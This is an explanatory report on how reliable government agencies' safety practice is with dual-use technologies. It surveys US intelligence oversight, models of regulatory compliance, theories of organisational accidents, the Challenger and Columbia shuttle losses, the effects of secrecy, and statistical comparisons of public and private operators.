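# How Reliable Is the Safety Practice of Government Agencies? Intelligence and Security Bureaucracies and the Governance of Dual-Use Technology

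## What the question is, and who checks the agencies

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and destructive uses. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and bombs. A dangerous microbe grown to develop a vaccine is also raw material for a weapon. Anyone who knows of an unrepaired flaw in a common program can either fix it or use it to break in. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model can help with both peaceful and destructive work. Governments build, hold, use and police all of these technologies. In the United States, much of this work is secret, and it is divided among the Energy Department, which makes the country's nuclear weapons, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and many smaller bodies.

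Safety practice means what an organisation does to prevent accidents, leaks, theft and unlawful use, which can differ from what its written rules require. Whether government agencies have good safety practice is an old question in nuclear and intelligence history. It has become pressing again because many proposals for governing dangerous technology give the job to an agency and assume it will be careful.

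### Four roles

An agency can be an operator, user, regulator or evaluator of a dangerous technology. An operator runs the hazardous activity itself, as the Energy Department and its contractors do when they handle plutonium at Los Alamos. A military office that buys a commercial AI model to summarise documents is a user. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a regulator because it licenses private power reactors and can shut them down. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, is an evaluator because it tests AI models built by companies. One agency can hold several roles at once. For example, the NSA operates surveillance systems, and an order of June 2026 gave it a part in judging private AI models.

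A good record in one role is weak evidence about another, because each role requires different skills and can go wrong in different ways. Safe operation requires trained crews, maintenance, and managers who will stop work even if it means missing a deadline. A regulator stops other people's work, so delays do it little harm, but it typically depends on the regulated firm for information and may grow too friendly with it. An evaluator needs skill at measurement, and its errors may go unnoticed for years. Some traits probably do carry over. If an agency misled a judge about its own surveillance, there is some reason to doubt its candour elsewhere. But a navy's good submarine safety record isn't enough to infer that it would write good rules for shipyards it does not own.

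Self-regulation is when the body that runs a hazardous activity also sets and enforces the safety rules for it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in a 1974 law and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the weapons plants ended up in the Energy Department, which still writes and enforces most of the nuclear safety rules for its own sites.

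### Trust and reliability

An agency's reliability is a matter of its record, and other people's trust in the agency can fail to match that record for decades, as happened with American intelligence. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a 2018 study by Congress's own research office, the Congressional Research Service, reports that before the mid-1970s Congress generally trusted the agencies to "more or less regulate" themselves, and that the subcommittees in charge of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supervised it in name only. Then newspapers reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. In 1975 the Senate and the House each set up an investigating committee, led by Frank Church and Otis Pike respectively, and their hearings revealed much more. Trust fell that year, but the conduct was years older, so trust had been at its highest while the record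 was poor.

Secrecy makes this kind of mismatch likely. In an open industry, customers, insurers, reporters and courts see many of the failures, so beliefs eventually come to match the record. Outsiders to a classified programme see only official reassurance, occasional leaks and whatever an overseer may publish. People with security clearances know more, but many of them work for the agency. Outsiders can also underrate an agency. One that has handled its work well for thirty years may be unable to prove it, and the public then judges it by a single leaked blunder rather than by thousands of uneventful days.

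That leaves independent overseers, bodies outside an agency's chain of command that can inspect it and report. The weight their findings deserve depends on whether they have access to the agency, may publish what they find, and keep their jobs afterwards.

### Who checks American agencies

The overseer closest to the work is the inspector general, who is only partly an outsider: an official inside a department who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general. They can read their agency's records, subpoena documents and hire their own staff. If one reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send the report unaltered to Congress within seven days. The head generally cannot block an inquiry, but the law makes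 an exception in some cases for national security, and this exception applies to the agencies this report covers.

Publication rules also vary. Most inspectors general, including the NSA's, must post their audit reports online within three days of submitting them, except for classified material. The inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence agencies as a group work under separate statutes that do not explicitly require them to post audits or publish their half-yearly reports, although Congress receives those reports. A count of published criticism will therefore show more about the NSA than about the CIA, for reasons unrelated to how either agency behaves.

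The weak point of inspectors general is their job security. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before removing one from a department. Early in 2025 President Trump removed 18 without notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court agreed that this was improper but did not reinstate them at that stage, because he could have given notice and removed them again. Inspectors general have also lost staff. In the Cabinet departments, which include Defense and Energy, the average inspector general's office had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service.

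The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, so no agency head can dismiss its chief. It has a statutory right of access to agency records, as GAO (2001) told Congress in testimony about the CIA. That right is weaker at intelligence agencies. In 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, to write the rules for GAO's access to them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) makes cooperation the general policy, bars blanket refusals and requires a written justification for each denial. But it also excludes most of what an auditor would want to see. If information falls under the intelligence committees' oversight, agencies generally may not give it to GAO for an audit of "core" activities, which include collection operations, analysis,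 counterintelligence and funding. Information about covert action and intelligence sources and methods is entirely off limits.

McClanahan (2024), a critic who testified to the House, called this a "severely restrictive interpretation" of GAO's authority. The wording supports him on core activities, but the rules are more generous on administrative matters than his phrase suggests. It is odder that the audited party drafted the terms of the audit.

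The Director's rules leave the core activities to the two intelligence committees of Congress, which the Senate created in 1976 and the House in 1977. Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities and significant failures. The committees have strong powers because they authorise the agencies' activities and Congress controls the money. But they mostly learn what the agencies tell them and can repeat little of it in public. Several other committees, among them Armed Services, Judiciary and Appropriations, share the jurisdiction. Critics think this weakens the intelligence committees, while defenders want more members of Congress to examine programmes the public cannot see. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called the whole system "dysfunctional", and the Congressional Research Service found that this verdict still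 influenced the debate in 2018.

Unlike the other overseers, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can refuse permission in advance. The Chief Justice designates its eleven federal district judges for terms of up to seven years. They rule on government requests to collect foreign intelligence, mainly inside the United States or against Americans, and can deny a request, approve it for a shorter period or attach conditions. The hearings are closed and the government is usually the only party, though a judge may appoint an outside expert to argue or advise. Judges also ask about earlier failures to obey the court's orders, so the court's files also serve as a compliance record.

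Section 702, a surveillance law, let agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The court approves the procedures for this surveillance but never rules on individual targets. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance that March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals last until their expiry date and that the court still supervises the surveillance.

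Independent boards also check the agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews hazardous work at the nuclear weapons sites. It issues formal recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot order a plant to close. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that two of the board's five seats were filled in August 2025, below the quorum of three. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that one member remained by late October. The staff kept reviewing the plutonium building at Los Alamos, but The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would be able to offer little except nonbinding advice.

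The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that President Trump moved to fire its two Democratic members, leaving one Republican, and that in July 2025 an appeals court let the firings stand while the lawsuit continued. The board still kept working, and its *Events and Press* page lists a 2026 report on Section 702.

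Members of such boards now have less legal protection than they once did. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to reach most commissions that write binding rules or enforce the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fits that description. The Court did not settle whether the ruling applies to boards that only advise. An overseer's silence is now weaker evidence of good practice than it was when the overseer was harder to fire, although this does not prove that any overseer has softened a finding.

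### Britain, and states with no overseer

In Britain, a 2016 law requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant for the most intrusive surveillance before it takes effect, except in emergencies. The commissioners' office also inspects the intelligence agencies and reports on their errors each year, and a separate tribunal hears complaints. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' policy and spending, but the prime minister nominates its members and can keep material out of its published reports. The National Audit Office does roughly GAO's job. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees nuclear weapons work, is part of the Ministry of Defence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a statutory body outside the ministry, licenses some of the sites, including Aldermaston, where Britain designs and makes its warheads.

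Many states have nothing comparable. China's Ministry of State Security and Russia's Federal Security Service answer to the political leadership, and no outside body can inspect them and publish its findings against that leadership's wishes. Failures can stay hidden for decades under such a system. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in 1957, and the Soviet government did not publicly admit it until 1989. A clean official record from such a state is therefore almost no evidence that its agencies are safe. Evidence about safety practice also comes disproportionately from countries whose overseers publish their findings, which alone can make those countries look worse than their closed rivals.

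### Reading accident evidence

The same problem arises inside a single country, and a little arithmetic makes it plain. The number of accidents on record is roughly

recorded accidents = operations × accident rate × share detected and disclosed.

Outsiders want to know a secret programme's accident rate, but they usually have only the number of accidents it disclosed. They don't know how many procedures it carried out or what share of its accidents it disclosed. Suppose a government laboratory has disclosed 12 accidents and a company has disclosed 3. The laboratory looks four times worse. But if it carried out 6,000 procedures and the company 500, its disclosed accident rate is 0.2% against the company's 0.6%, and it looks three times better. If the laboratory disclosed only a tenth of its accidents while the company disclosed all of them, the laboratory's true rate is 2%, which is worse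 than the company's.

Critics often call the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because official statistics show few refusals. The court replies that the attorney general's figures have generally counted only final applications, after the government has already rewritten or dropped the ones a judge disliked. When the federal courts' administrative office counted from the draft stage, it found 637 applications for surveillance or searches in 2023–2024. Judges denied 29 in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, about a quarter in total. How often judges appear to intervene therefore depends heavily on whether drafts are counted. However, the court has an interest in defending itself, and a high rate of corrections could just as well mean that the government submits poor drafts.

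The share of problems detected can also change while conduct stays the same. The Partnership for Public Service found that inspectors general in the Cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they had averaged in 2020–2024. It is more likely that fewer people were looking for problems than that the departments had improved, though the Partnership's figures count reports and cannot show whether the remaining ones are more thorough.

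Accident inquiries have a different bias, because they examine only sites where something has gone badly wrong. Investigators often have legal powers and plenty of staff, and they produce the most detailed accounts of safety practice that outsiders read. If they find that a crew had been skipping a check, they may wrongly call that the cause, since crews at a dozen sites without accidents, where nobody held an inquiry, may have skipped it too. Successful safety work leaves few records. A technician who notices a bad valve may close it and write only one line in a log. Near-miss reports and routine inspections of sites where nothing happened are usually more useful than disaster inquiries for judging how common a fault is.

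A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If an agency has run n independent operations without an accident, its accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% level of confidence. Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of nearly 6%. For the worst kinds of accident, where even one is too many, no agency can build up enough history to show by counting accidents that the risk is low enough, so analysts have to look at near misses and the condition of the safeguards.

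Judging an agency's safety record also requires a comparison. We can't tell whether an accident rate of 0.4% is good or bad without knowing what rate a private firm would have doing the same work. Private firms run power stations and hospitals, but none keeps an arsenal of nuclear warheads, so this comparison is unavailable for some of the most dangerous work.

Single cases still have some value. One well-documented instance of an agency hiding a leak from its overseer proves that the overseer can be fooled, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

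## Theory: why an agency's incentives differ from a company's

We can work out what a secret programme's managers gain or lose by being careful, even if nobody can count its accidents. Economists have done this for companies for decades. Many agencies do the same work as companies under the same safety and pollution rules, but their managers face different costs when they obey a rule and different risks when they break it.

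### When obeying a rule pays

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, start from the usual theory of regulation, in which an organisation obeys a rule when complying costs less than it can expect to lose by violating it. In symbols, it complies if

D + I < p(1 − a)F + R.

Here D is the direct cost of the equipment or procedure the rule requires, and I is the cost of obtaining the money for it. On the other side, p is the chance of a penalty, a is the chance that an appeal overturns it, F is the size of the penalty, and R covers other losses, such as customers who leave.

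A filter costs an agency and a firm the same, so D is equal. But the firm can usually pass the cost on to its customers or, if it is a regulated monopoly, ask the body that sets its prices for an increase. An agency's manager has to persuade politicians to raise a charge or take money from something else, and politics also makes it hard to keep a reserve for such costs, so I is larger for the agency. Regulators penalise agencies less often, so p is smaller, and agencies win more of their appeals to courts and legislatures, so a is larger. R is smaller because an agency has no shareholders and few competitors, and because a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close an agency that provides an essential service. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. They treat F as equal for both, which is generous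 to agencies, since they also cite evidence that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators.

Suppose a firm and an agency run identical plants, and a new rule requires each to install a filter. The fine for not installing one is $20 million. The numbers here are invented.

| | Firm | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the filter (D) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of obtaining the money (I) | 1 | 5 |
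| Total cost of complying | 11 | 15 |
| Chance of a penalty (p) | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that an appeal succeeds (a) | 10% | 50% |
| Expected fine | 12.6 | 4 |
| Other losses (R) | 3 | 1 |
| Total expected cost of violating | 15.6 | 5 |

The firm fits the filter because complying costs it 11, which is less than 15.6, but the agency does not because complying costs it 15, which is more than 5. For fines alone to change the agency's decision, the regulator would have to raise the fine from $20 million to more than $70 million, and taxpayers would pay it. Even if the agency could raise funds as cheaply as the firm, it would not fit the filter, because complying would cost it 11, still well above 5.

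The low chance of a penalty comes from the regulator's calculation. In the model, a regulator punishes a violation when it expects to lose more by ignoring it than by punishing it. Suppose ignoring the missing filter means a loss of 6 in public benefit, whoever the violator is. Punishing the firm uses 3 in staff time, plus a 10% chance of losing the appeal and the 6 with it, for an expected loss of 3.6. Punishing the agency means a loss of 4, because the regulator may depend on its services or sympathise with its managers, plus a 50% chance of losing the 6, for an expected loss of 7. The regulator therefore fines the firm but not the agency.

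The agency's choice changes if an inspector can halt work at its plant until it has a filter. If the inspector has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and a halt costs the agency 30 in missed deliveries, the expected cost of violating rises from 5 to 20. That is above the 15 it costs to comply, so the agency complies. Here the inspector only needs a one-in-three chance of catching the fault. A halt works where a fine fails because it interferes with the mission, which managers care about even when someone else pays their fines. But if the agency's superiors cancel half of the inspector's orders, the expected cost of violating drops to 12.5 and the agency doesn't install the filter. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no power to halt work.

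The model predicts that agencies violate rules more often than similar firms and that regulators punish agencies less severely. Konisky and Teodoro's data on air and water pollution broadly fit both predictions. However, the model describes a manager who knows the rule and weighs whether to break it. Many accidents happen to people who think they are following the rules, and the size of the fine hardly matters to them.

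### Can one agency regulate another?

James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal described the problem earlier and more starkly in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), which examines what happens when one agency must change another's behaviour to reach a public goal. Koppell's *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (1998) sorts their argument into four obstacles. First, a regulator can't cut off another agency's funds. Second, the other agency has competing goals. The Boston Housing Authority, for example, attributed its many housing code violations to the need to keep rents low. Third, the regulator doesn't control the other agency's budget, staff or structure. Fourth, each agency can mobilise allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and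 Teodoro).

Koppell objects that all of Wilson and Rachal's examples are public bodies. Without private cases for comparison, their evidence fits equally well with the claim that government can't regulate anyone. His own comparison used 16 published case studies, eight public and eight private, and found no stark difference in how regulators dealt with the two groups. Courts played an active part in four of the public cases and only two of the private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal's argument implies. Sixteen cases that other people chose for other purposes can't settle much, but Koppell's objection is a good one. He also notes that companies have more money than agencies and fewer limits on political activity, so they may be better at lobbying to escape a rule.

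American law creates some of the obstacles. Davies and Probst (2001) explain in *Regulating Government* that the Justice Department represents most federal agencies in court and will not let one sue another, because it regards them all as parts of a single executive under the president. EPA therefore cannot sue a polluting federal department. States can sue, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that they could not fine the federal government for past violations of two major pollution laws, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress waived it for one of them, the hazardous waste law, later that year. In 1999, after regulators fined an Army base in Alaska, Senator Ted Stevens of that state added a clause to the defence budget that barred the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties unless Congress approved each one. Fellow feeling among officials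 is another obstacle, and some of those whom Davies and Probst interviewed referred to other federal agencies as "we".

Both sides cite the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity in the American South. When TVA lost in court over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, it went to Congress and won an exemption. The compliance model predicts this kind of successful appeal. But Durant (1981), in *EPA, TVA and Pollution Control*, studied two other disputes from the 1970s and was more hopeful. TVA complied fairly quickly with EPA's policy on heat pollution but resisted its limits on sulphur dioxide for years. Since both disputes involved the same agency and the same regulator, agencies' general reluctance to obey each other cannot explain the difference. Durant concluded that federal agencies "can be made distinctly vulnerable to public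 regulation", and that their resistance may do less harm than people commonly assume.

TVA eventually gave way on air pollution. Jolley (2000), in *Second-generation conflict in the Tennessee Valley*, recounts that a citizens' lawsuit led to a court-approved settlement and puts TVA's compliance costs at $760 million. GAO's *TVA's Clean Air Settlement With EPA* (1980) estimated much more, $6.063 billion, because it covered ten power stations for the rest of their working lives. A second dispute began in 1999, when EPA accused TVA and seven private utilities of modifying old coal plants without permits. EPA sued the private utilities but issued only an administrative order against TVA. Despite this dispute, Jolley too concluded that government can regulate itself in the public interest. A 2011 settlement, which four states and three environmental groups helped bring about, required TVA to invest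 up to $5.3 billion and pay a $10 million civil penalty, according to EPOnline's *CAA Settlement Requires TVA to Invest Up to $5.3B* (2011).

Durant's optimism therefore has some support, but it depends on certain conditions. Much of the pressure on TVA came from citizens, states and campaign groups, who knew that its power stations existed and could find out what they emitted. TVA also has its own lawyers, so the Justice Department's rule against suits between agencies does not shield it. A classified weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency meets few of these conditions. Pressure can still build up inside government over time. An EPA official told Davies and Probst that the Defense and Energy Departments had once routinely refused to accept that hazardous waste law applied to them, and that this was "pretty much" over by 2001.

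### The case for agencies

None of this makes private ownership safe. Rowthorn and Chang, in *The Political Economy of Privatisation*, find no strong economic reason to think large private enterprises are superior, provided the government has the will and the power to make a public enterprise work well. For dangerous technology, one can argue further that public ownership has advantages. A company that runs a slower test to catch one more serious fault may lose customers to rivals that don't. If it skips the test and there is a disaster, its owners lose at most what they invested, even if the damage to everyone else is a thousand times greater. An agency has no owners to enrich and no rival selling the same thing for less. It will probably still exist in forty years, when the waste it buries today might leak. It can post armed guards and legally forbid others to do the same work. It may know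 from intercepted messages which foreign service is trying to steal its designs, and its staff have passed more thorough background checks than most employers could carry out.

Agencies have a limited advantage because they don't seek profit. A manager who cannot pocket savings has less reason to cut corners than a contractor who keeps whatever is left of a fixed price. But agencies still have budgets and deadlines, and a programme that misses a deadline can lose its funding. Contractors also run most American nuclear weapons sites, so the profit motive still applies there.

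Wilson and Richardson (1985), in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation*, compared a large public electricity company with a large private one in each of three American states, at a time when regulators and campaigners wanted utilities to save energy. The private company did more in all three states, contrary to the argument, often made for public ownership, that a public body will respond more readily to what the public wants. A manager at Los Angeles's public utility said scornfully of its private neighbour that if the state regulator told it "to make electricity from widgets", it would have to obey. The study consisted of interviews at six companies, and energy conservation is not safety. Still, the manager identified the mechanism well. The private utility had an outside regulator that could refuse its price increases, while the public one answered to an appointed board and the city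 council.

Rivalry between states can replace rivalry between firms, and in some ways it is worse. A government can impose the same costly test on every firm in an industry, so that no firm falls behind by running it. No one can do that to states, which have to rely on treaties, and compliance is hard to check when a programme is secret. Fear of losing a war is also a stronger motive than fear of losing customers. The United States began building the atomic bomb in a race against Germany. By late 1944 its investigators had learned that the German project was nowhere near a weapon, but the American project did not slow down. On the other hand, a race between states usually has fewer competitors than a race between firms, and a government that takes over a technology at home ends the domestic race. An agency with no foreign competitor, such as one that stores old vaccine samples, has less reason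 to hurry.

Institutions tend to have longer horizons than the people who run them. American agencies get most of their money a year at a time, and political appointees often leave within a few years, well before a neglected building starts to fail. Career staff stay longer and can preserve knowledge, but they do not set the budget. Davies and Probst saw weak management, staffing and accountability as bigger obstacles than lack of money to cleaning up the Energy Department's old weapons sites. They doubted that any amount of money would get the work done until those improved.

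Legal authority is most useful to an agency acting as a regulator. When an agency operates something dangerous, legal authority can undermine safety, because the powers that let the agency guard a site also help it keep inspectors out. That authority can also include immunity from fines.

Secret threat information and vetted staff are a more solid advantage. They often let an agency do things against spies, thieves and saboteurs that a company cannot. But vetting can fail, as it did with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Neither advantage prevents equipment failures such as a stuck valve, and an agency with excellent guards may still have poor maintenance. The case for agencies is therefore considerably stronger for theft than for accidents.

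### Two theories of accidents

Apart from whether managers want to be careful, there is a debate about whether careful managers can prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because the design of the system makes them unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare.

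Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, because no rulebook covers every combination of faults. Tightly coupled systems, however, leave no time to improvise, so they need strict central control. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of management at once, and he thought no organisation could supply them.

Researchers in the high-reliability school, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that seemed to do exactly that: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Their explanations for why so little went wrong included leaders who put safety before output, backup equipment and people, constant training, close attention to small errors, and a habit of passing emergency decisions to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. A carrier has a strict hierarchy,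 but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.

The two theories predict different things about backups. If two alarms each fail one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together one time in ten thousand, and the high-reliability school would count the second alarm as a large gain. Perrow's followers would look for something the alarms share. If they share a power supply that fails one time in a thousand, they will fail together about eleven times in ten thousand. Backups also make a system more complex, and they may encourage operators to take more risk. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that extra safeguards will cause some accidents, and that accidents will depend more on the type of technology than on the quality of management. The high-reliability theory predicts that two organisations with the same technology can have very different records,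 and that the worse one can learn from the better.

Neither theory deals much with ownership. The high-reliability studies help the case for agencies, since the Navy and air traffic control were both public bodies. However, these organisations practised the same operation many times a day, saw their errors at once, and had money for training and spare equipment. A laboratory that runs a dangerous experiment four times a year gets much less practice. The school also attributes reliability partly to organisational culture, which is difficult to measure. *NASA Cultures*, part of a history of the American space agency, records that La Porte himself called it a "slippery concept".

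The theories are hard to test against each other, because Perrow's allows for long periods without accidents and the other allows for accidents wherever management was poor. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tried to test them using archives on American nuclear weapons. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, drew on both theories and found neither entirely suitable.

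### How a warning becomes routine

NASA has lost two space shuttles, and the investigations are the best-known evidence of how a capable agency can gradually become unsafe. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, and wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

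The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, puts more weight on the years before that call than on the managers who took part in it. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the O-rings, but this had happened on earlier flights, and each time engineers and managers judged the damage acceptable and flew again. Those judgements made sense to them at the time. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they thought they had solved the problem. Some incidents happened in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely, while others happened so often that they came to seem normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm.

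By her account, NASA always stopped flights to repair faults that were clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not delay the schedule to study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Meeting the schedule helped NASA secure its annual funding from Congress. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to match its number of flights to its resources, but Congress and the White House decided what those resources were.

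The pattern recurred with Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* quotes a message sent during the mission that dismissed the danger partly because "we have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights". The foam had made a hole in the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, again killing all seven people aboard.

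NASA officials assured the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this "did not reflect reality". The Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at its field centres still got most of their funds from the programmes they were supposed to check. GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place thirteen years later. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations. Such a body is much the same remedy as the inspector in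 the worked example.

The agency in the example knows that it is breaking a rule, whereas many people at NASA believed that the shuttle was safe because they had followed every procedure. A penalty does not deter people who think they are following the rules. An inspector can help in such a case only if able to test the equipment independently instead of relying on the programme's own assessment, and NASA's safety staff could not do this.

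The failures in this history also can't be neatly classed as public or private. Managers at a private firm overruled the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch. In the 1990s NASA passed much of its safety work to a contractor and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections, which left fewer of its own experts to notice trouble. Like other accident inquiries, the two accident inquiries here can't show how common the same drift away from safe practice is elsewhere.

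### What secrecy changes

People throughout NASA knew about the O-ring damage and the foam, and nobody had to hide either. Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to describe how senior officials still failed to see how serious the problems were. They depended on the project engineers for information, and the engineers sent them reports concluding that the faults were acceptable. This can happen in an organisation with no classified work, but classification makes it worse, because staff may be committing a crime if they tell an outsider about a fault, and often are not allowed to discuss it even with colleagues in the next building.

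In the compliance model, classification most directly reduces the chance of getting caught. Konisky and Teodoro assume that the regulator knows about every violation, which is a fair simplification for a power station with a chimney but not for a classified programme. In the worked example, the inspector raised the agency's expected cost of violating to 20. If classification hides half of all violations from the inspector, the regulator and the public, that cost falls to 10. Complying still costs 15, so the agency leaves the filter off, even though its managers are as honest as before.

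Secrecy makes failures easier to conceal because fewer people can expose them and officials have a respectable reason to say nothing. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a secrecy claim protects security or only prevents embarrassment, and officials sometimes find it hard to tell too. After an American military plane crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued and requested the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. When the families obtained the declassified report around 2000, it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. The government maintained that its original claim had been honest, and the courts declined to reopen the case.

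Secrecy also keeps out critics who might notice problems that insiders have stopped seeing. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, showed at a televised hearing that O-ring rubber lost its spring in iced water. A classified programme can bring in independent scientists, but it has to clear them first, and they cannot take their doubts to the press. Openness does not guarantee safety, since NASA was about as open as a large technical agency gets and still lost the shuttle Columbia.

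Learning slows down when sites can't share reports, because each site sees few failures on its own. Suppose a type of valve sticks about once every ten years at each of twenty sites. If the sites share their reports, their engineers will see about two cases a year and may soon find the cause. If they can't, engineers at each site will wait ten years on average for their first case, and some will retire before they see a second.

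But secrecy also prevents harm that openness can cause. A foreign government may use a full report on a fault at a uranium enrichment plant to build a better plant. A paper on how a laboratory made a virus spread more easily might help someone repeat the work, and publishing a software flaw before a fix exists helps attackers exploit it. Keeping such knowledge secret is part of safety practice for a dual-use technology, and an agency that published all its near misses would also be careless. How much to publish depends on the technology. A report of a forklift accident in a weapons plant reveals almost nothing, while a blueprint of the weapon may be dangerous for decades.

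Secrecy damages incentives mostly because it withholds information from inspectors and other sites. An agency can often give its inspectors security clearances and so limit this damage while still keeping information from foreign governments, criminals and the general public, which is where most of the benefit of secrecy comes from. If every cleared person is equally likely to leak, adding 20 inspectors to a programme with 5,000 staff raises the expected number of leaks by 0.4%. The true increase is probably somewhat higher, since an inspector who visits every site knows more than an engineer who works at one.

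## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

The compliance model predicts that public bodies commit more violations than private ones and receive lighter punishment. Researchers can test these predictions only where many public and private bodies do the same work under the same rules and someone records the violations. This is possible for power stations, hospitals and waterworks, but not for weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies.

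### Air and drinking water

Konisky and Teodoro tested both predictions on EPA's records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011 and, from 2010 to 2013, for all 4,277 water utilities in the country that served at least 10,000 people. The study included hospitals because they pollute the air, not to assess patient care. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. Most of these owners were towns, counties and other local bodies. The federal government owned 15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities.

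For air pollution, the study recorded whether regulators found a plant out of compliance at any time in a given year, and whether they classed it as a high-priority violator, meaning it was failing, often persistently, to meet core obligations such as emission limits. For water, the study counted health violations (too much of a contaminant, or a missing treatment step) and monitoring violations (missed tests and late reports). Konisky and Teodoro regard monitoring violations as the better sign of how managers behave, because a utility that draws from a dirty river may exceed a limit through no fault of its own.

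A raw comparison would mislead, because a public hospital may serve a poorer area than a private one, and poverty might affect compliance whoever owns the building. The air model was therefore, in outline,

log-odds of a violation = β × public + controls + state effect + year effect.

Here "public" is 1 for a government-owned plant and 0 for a private one, so β measures the effect of public ownership. The controls were the plant's type and size, its past violations, recent inspections and penalties, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of its county. The water model also controlled for the system's age, the source of its water and whether it bought that water from a wholesaler. State and year fixed effects give each state and each year its own baseline, so that the effect of a lenient state regulator or a national recession is not mistaken for an effect of ownership.

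In the air data, β was positive for both measures, and public ownership raised a typical plant's chance of each kind of violation by about one percentage point. In an average year, about 11% of the plants were out of compliance and about 5% were high-priority violators, so one point is a 9% rise in ordinary non-compliance and a 20% rise in high-priority violations. The press got these figures from Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. They are correct, but "20% more" sounds like a wider gap than six plants in a hundred rather than five. They are also rough, because the paper rounds the effect to a whole percentage point, and the true rise in high-priority violations could be anything from about 10% to 30%.

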